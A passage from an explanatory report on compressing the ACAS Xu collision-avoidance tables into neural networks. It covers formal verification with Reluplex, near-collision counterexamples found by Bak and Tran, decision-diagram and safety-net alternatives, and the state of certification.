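The explanation is plausible, but the network did better in both of these encounters. Since the totals are almost equal, there must be nearly as many in which it did worse. Smoothness alone is also not enough, because the first array was just as smooth as the final one and had 25% more near collisions than the table. The arrays are smooth only in distance, angles and speeds, and still switch abruptly from one network to another when tau changes.

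The networks' advantage might also disappear if the table were read by interpolating between neighbouring grid points, which would make its scores continuous too. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as working this way, while Boniol and colleagues, like the 2018 paper, describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point. Interpolating would be slower, because with six variables it means reading up to 64 grid points instead of one. Julian and colleagues did not compare the networks with an interpolated table.

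### What the encounters left out

Both the table and the networks alerted in more than half of the encounters. That rate would be intolerable in ordinary traffic, but Julian and colleagues warned in 2016 that their encounter set concentrated on near misses. They wrote that earlier alerts often mean more unnecessary ones, and that further analysis was needed to determine whether the network would still alert less than the table in a broader set.

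Some test sets include more distant traffic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes encounters with miss distances spread evenly up to 10,000 feet horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically. The 2018 paper mentions varied geometries but does not give the miss distances for its 10 million encounters. Its claim of greater efficiency is based partly on the lower alert rate, and the alerts that annoy pilots most occur in encounters that were never dangerous.

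The paper also includes one simulation with ten aircraft, which started at random positions and velocities and flew straight unless the network advised a turn. Each aircraft combined the scores for the other nine through utility fusion. Over 80 seconds, no two came closer than 5,564 feet, about eleven times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. A few reversed their turns as different intruders became the most urgent threat. Julian and colleagues did not repeat the run with the table or with no avoidance system, so it is unclear how close the aircraft would otherwise have come.

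## What have later checks found about the networks' safety?

Julian and colleagues acknowledged in the 2018 paper that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee that the networks behave correctly in every possible state. A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is limited, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds. It could therefore give a bad advisory in a state that falls between two simulated ones. Julian's team suggested formal verification, which proves statements about a network mathematically instead of testing examples.

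### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that checks whether a network has a stated property, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. (Guy Katz led this work, with Julian and Kochenderfer as co-authors; Sydney Katz led the 2025 review of collision avoidance.) The program searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. If it completes the search without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

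The ReLUs make this search difficult. Each one is either active or inactive (with an output of zero). Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can handle. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Reluplex therefore runs the simplex method without enforcing the ReLU rule at first, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often had only one possible state left.

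Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks, which they released with the program. These differ slightly from the networks in the 2018 paper. They have 50 units in each hidden layer instead of 45, which gives each network 13,305 parameters instead of 10,850, and they treat the lowest score as the best. The results were as follows:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out on 4 |
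| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 4. Intruder close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
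| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: clear of conflict or another weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Nearby intruder after a weak right turn: strong left turn | 1 | Held |
| 10. Distant intruder after a strong left turn: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

Katz and colleagues decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found a state in which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the table's, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

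The proofs have a small weakness because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they did not claim that this made the results completely certain.

A bigger limitation is that some of the properties are weak evidence of safety. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. The aircraft are less than a second from colliding, and no turn could separate them in time. A network could therefore have this property without preventing any collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer describe properties of this kind as sanity checks that a good network should pass but that do not guarantee safety over a whole encounter.

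The released networks have since become a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an ACAS Xu benchmark among those the competing tools attempted. The competition caps the combined time limits for a benchmark's problems at six hours, whereas Reluplex spent about 110 hours on property 1 alone in 2017.

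### From single advisories to whole encounters

A proof that a system prevents collisions has to account for how the aircraft move after each advisory. Julian worked on two methods for this in 2019, both using simplified systems.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues looked for advisories that were not "safeable" in networks for VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. An advisory is safeable if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by strengthening or reversing it. If the system always picks a safeable advisory when one exists, an aircraft that starts from a safeable position will always have a way to avoid a collision. Reluplex can therefore check safety across a whole encounter by checking single outputs.

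The researchers divided the unsafe regions into small slices with straight edges and ran 42,032 searches. In 3,957 of them (9.4%), Reluplex found a state in which the network gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed. In about two thirds of these states, the network advised "clear of conflict".

Some counterexamples revealed real faults, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision was imminent. Many others lay on the boundary between two advisories. For example, the region where a climb is unsafe and the region where a descent is unsafe can meet at a single point. The network then has to switch advisories at exactly that point, and an approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues considered this requirement too strict and proposed allowing a small margin.

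In the other paper, Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters forward in time. They divided the possible states into small cells and used verification tools to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. They then worked out all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the process. The method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft can go, so if it finds no way to reach a near mid-air collision, the real system can't reach one either.

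They used this method to prove that networks for both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS were safe, as long as the aircraft kept within set limits on acceleration and turn rate. The guarantee no longer held when they relaxed the limits far enough, though changing the online costs or lowering the penalty for alerting could make a network safe again. The proofs covered only a narrow set of encounters. In HorizontalCAS the ownship always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and in the VerticalCAS proofs the intruder stayed level.

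These proofs are consistent with the thousands of counterexamples in the other paper, because the VerticalCAS networks and the test were both different. The search for unsafe advisories included states that an aircraft might never enter if it had followed the network's earlier advice, while the forward method counted only states that the aircraft could reach.

### Near collisions under ideal conditions

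The released ACAS Xu networks did worse in a similar test. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assumed the easiest possible conditions, with perfect sensors, an ownship that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The test covered the networks' full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft.

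Bak and Tran started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether an encounter could lead there from outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To make this feasible, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. States that rounded to the same values got the same advisory, so they only had to run the network once for each group. Whenever the search found a path to a near collision, they replayed it without rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

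Bak and Tran usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. In one failure, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flew at 114 feet per second. The ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path, and if both aircraft had continued straight, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, as calculated from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list. But the network advised right turns for almost a minute, which turned the ownship nearly 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

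Bak and Tran also proved the system safe for part of the speed range, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and inputs rounded to 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the rounded version. The speeds are also high, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise and much faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. With the ownship at 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again, but narrowly, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart at the end.

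Failures were rare in random tests. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. In the typical near collision, the ownship flew very slowly, at about 130 feet per second, and the intruder flew at about 1,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was less than one near collision in every ten batches. These rates can't be compared with the 2018 paper's, because its encounters included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders and were not drawn evenly from all speeds and directions.

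Designers judge collision avoidance systems by average risk, and a system with a low average can still cause a few collisions. Bak and Tran looked for the worst cases, so their results do not contradict the paper's simulations. But their results do show that noisy sensors and unpredictable intruders do not cause all of the remaining failures.

Bak and Tran did not test the table, so it is unclear whether compression caused the failures. In one case the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. The networks presumably have the same range as the table used to train them, so the table might well have failed too.

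Another case looks more like a fault of the network. The intruder's direction is an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". When the intruder crossed that line, a few seconds before the near collision, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump in the input was the likely cause. A table should have the same scores at both ends, because they describe the same situation. Only a run with the original table could show whether the network was also at fault in the other case, the turn into the intruder's path.

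### Which table should the networks match?

In tests by Boniol and colleagues, the released networks' agreement with the ACAS Xu tables on turns was low, at 57–70%. But the networks probably learned from a different table, so this result may not show whether they are safe.

Boniol and colleagues' tables have 10 values of tau, 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles and 12 for each speed. That makes about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or 449 million in all, compared with 120 million in the 2018 paper's table. The released networks also use nine tau values instead of ten. Boniol and colleagues cite the ACAS Xu standard, which dates from December 2020, more than three years after the networks came out, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the logic.

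The comparison is also hard to interpret because Boniol and colleagues used only the first of the nine networks for each previous advisory and do not say whether they tested it only on states at its own tau value. If they included other tau values, they tested the networks on states for which the system would never use them.

### Exact copies of the table's advice

Boniol and colleagues proposed replacing the tables with binary decision diagrams, which introduce no approximation error. A diagram finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. They numbered the grid values and wrote each state as 30 binary digits, so each question is about one digit. If two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

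Reordering the questions reduced the diagram for one table from about 902,000 decision points to 484,000. The final diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. All five together need about 12 MB, which is several times as much as the networks but far below the 120 MB limit. Each diagram gives its table's advisory at every grid point. On the four embedded boards, the diagram that Boniol and colleagues timed took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, at least 25 times faster than the network.

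The diagrams are this small because they leave out the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the diagrams to one intruder. Without scores, the system also can't average over uncertain states or apply online costs. Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger, a problem they leave to future work.

The diagrams also make it easy to check properties of the table. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties and found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories. They ask whether the tables or the properties should define correct behaviour. Much of the conflict disappears, though, because Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for one particular previous advisory, and all six hold in the table for that advisory. This includes property 8, which the network violated. Properties 1 and 2 concern the size of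 the scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so it is unclear how Boniol and colleagues tested them.

Safety nets keep the neural network but correct its mistakes. The developer compares the network with the table and stores the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if the state is not listed. Christensen and colleagues tested safety nets on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in August 2026. The safety nets reproduced the table's advice at every grid point. They were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units.

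The list of exceptions grows with the table. Julian and Kochenderfer's version of HorizontalCAS has 21.8 million states, so a network that gets 99.65% of them right leaves about 76,000 exceptions. A network that got 98% of the 449 million states in Boniol and colleagues' tables right would leave about 9 million. Christensen and colleagues note that the full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed. Christensen and colleagues' networks do not preserve the scores either.

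Their guarantee applies only to grid points. Rounding each state to the nearest grid point would extend the guarantee to the states in between, but it would remove the smooth boundaries that Julian and colleagues thought had helped their networks outperform the table. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that covered whole regions between grid points, but only for one tau value and one pair of speeds. Its networks alone took up 122 MB or more.

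Decision diagrams and safety nets both guarantee that a system gives the same advice as the table, but they do not prove that the advice prevents collisions, so any fault in the table remains in the system.

### Has a certified system used these networks?

In December 2020 EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, announced a standard for ACAS Xu. *ED-275 Vol. II "Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu"* (2020) describes the algorithms for tracking aircraft and choosing advisories. Boniol and colleagues describe the operational system as relying on lookup tables, and the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues attributes the decision logic of ACAS X to dynamic programming, so the standard does not mean that regulators have approved the neural networks.

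No approved collision avoidance system appears to use neural networks of this kind. The 2018 paper called their use in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented", and in August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described certification as a future step. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration have issued only initial guidance on certifying AI systems. Under the European guidance, developers should show that a network behaves reliably throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare cases, and statistical tests alone are not enough to show this.

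Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted some machine learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, into existing certification processes up to level C, the third-highest of five safety levels. Collision avoidance would probably have to meet a higher level because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. At those higher levels, standard verification methods are not sufficient for neural networks.
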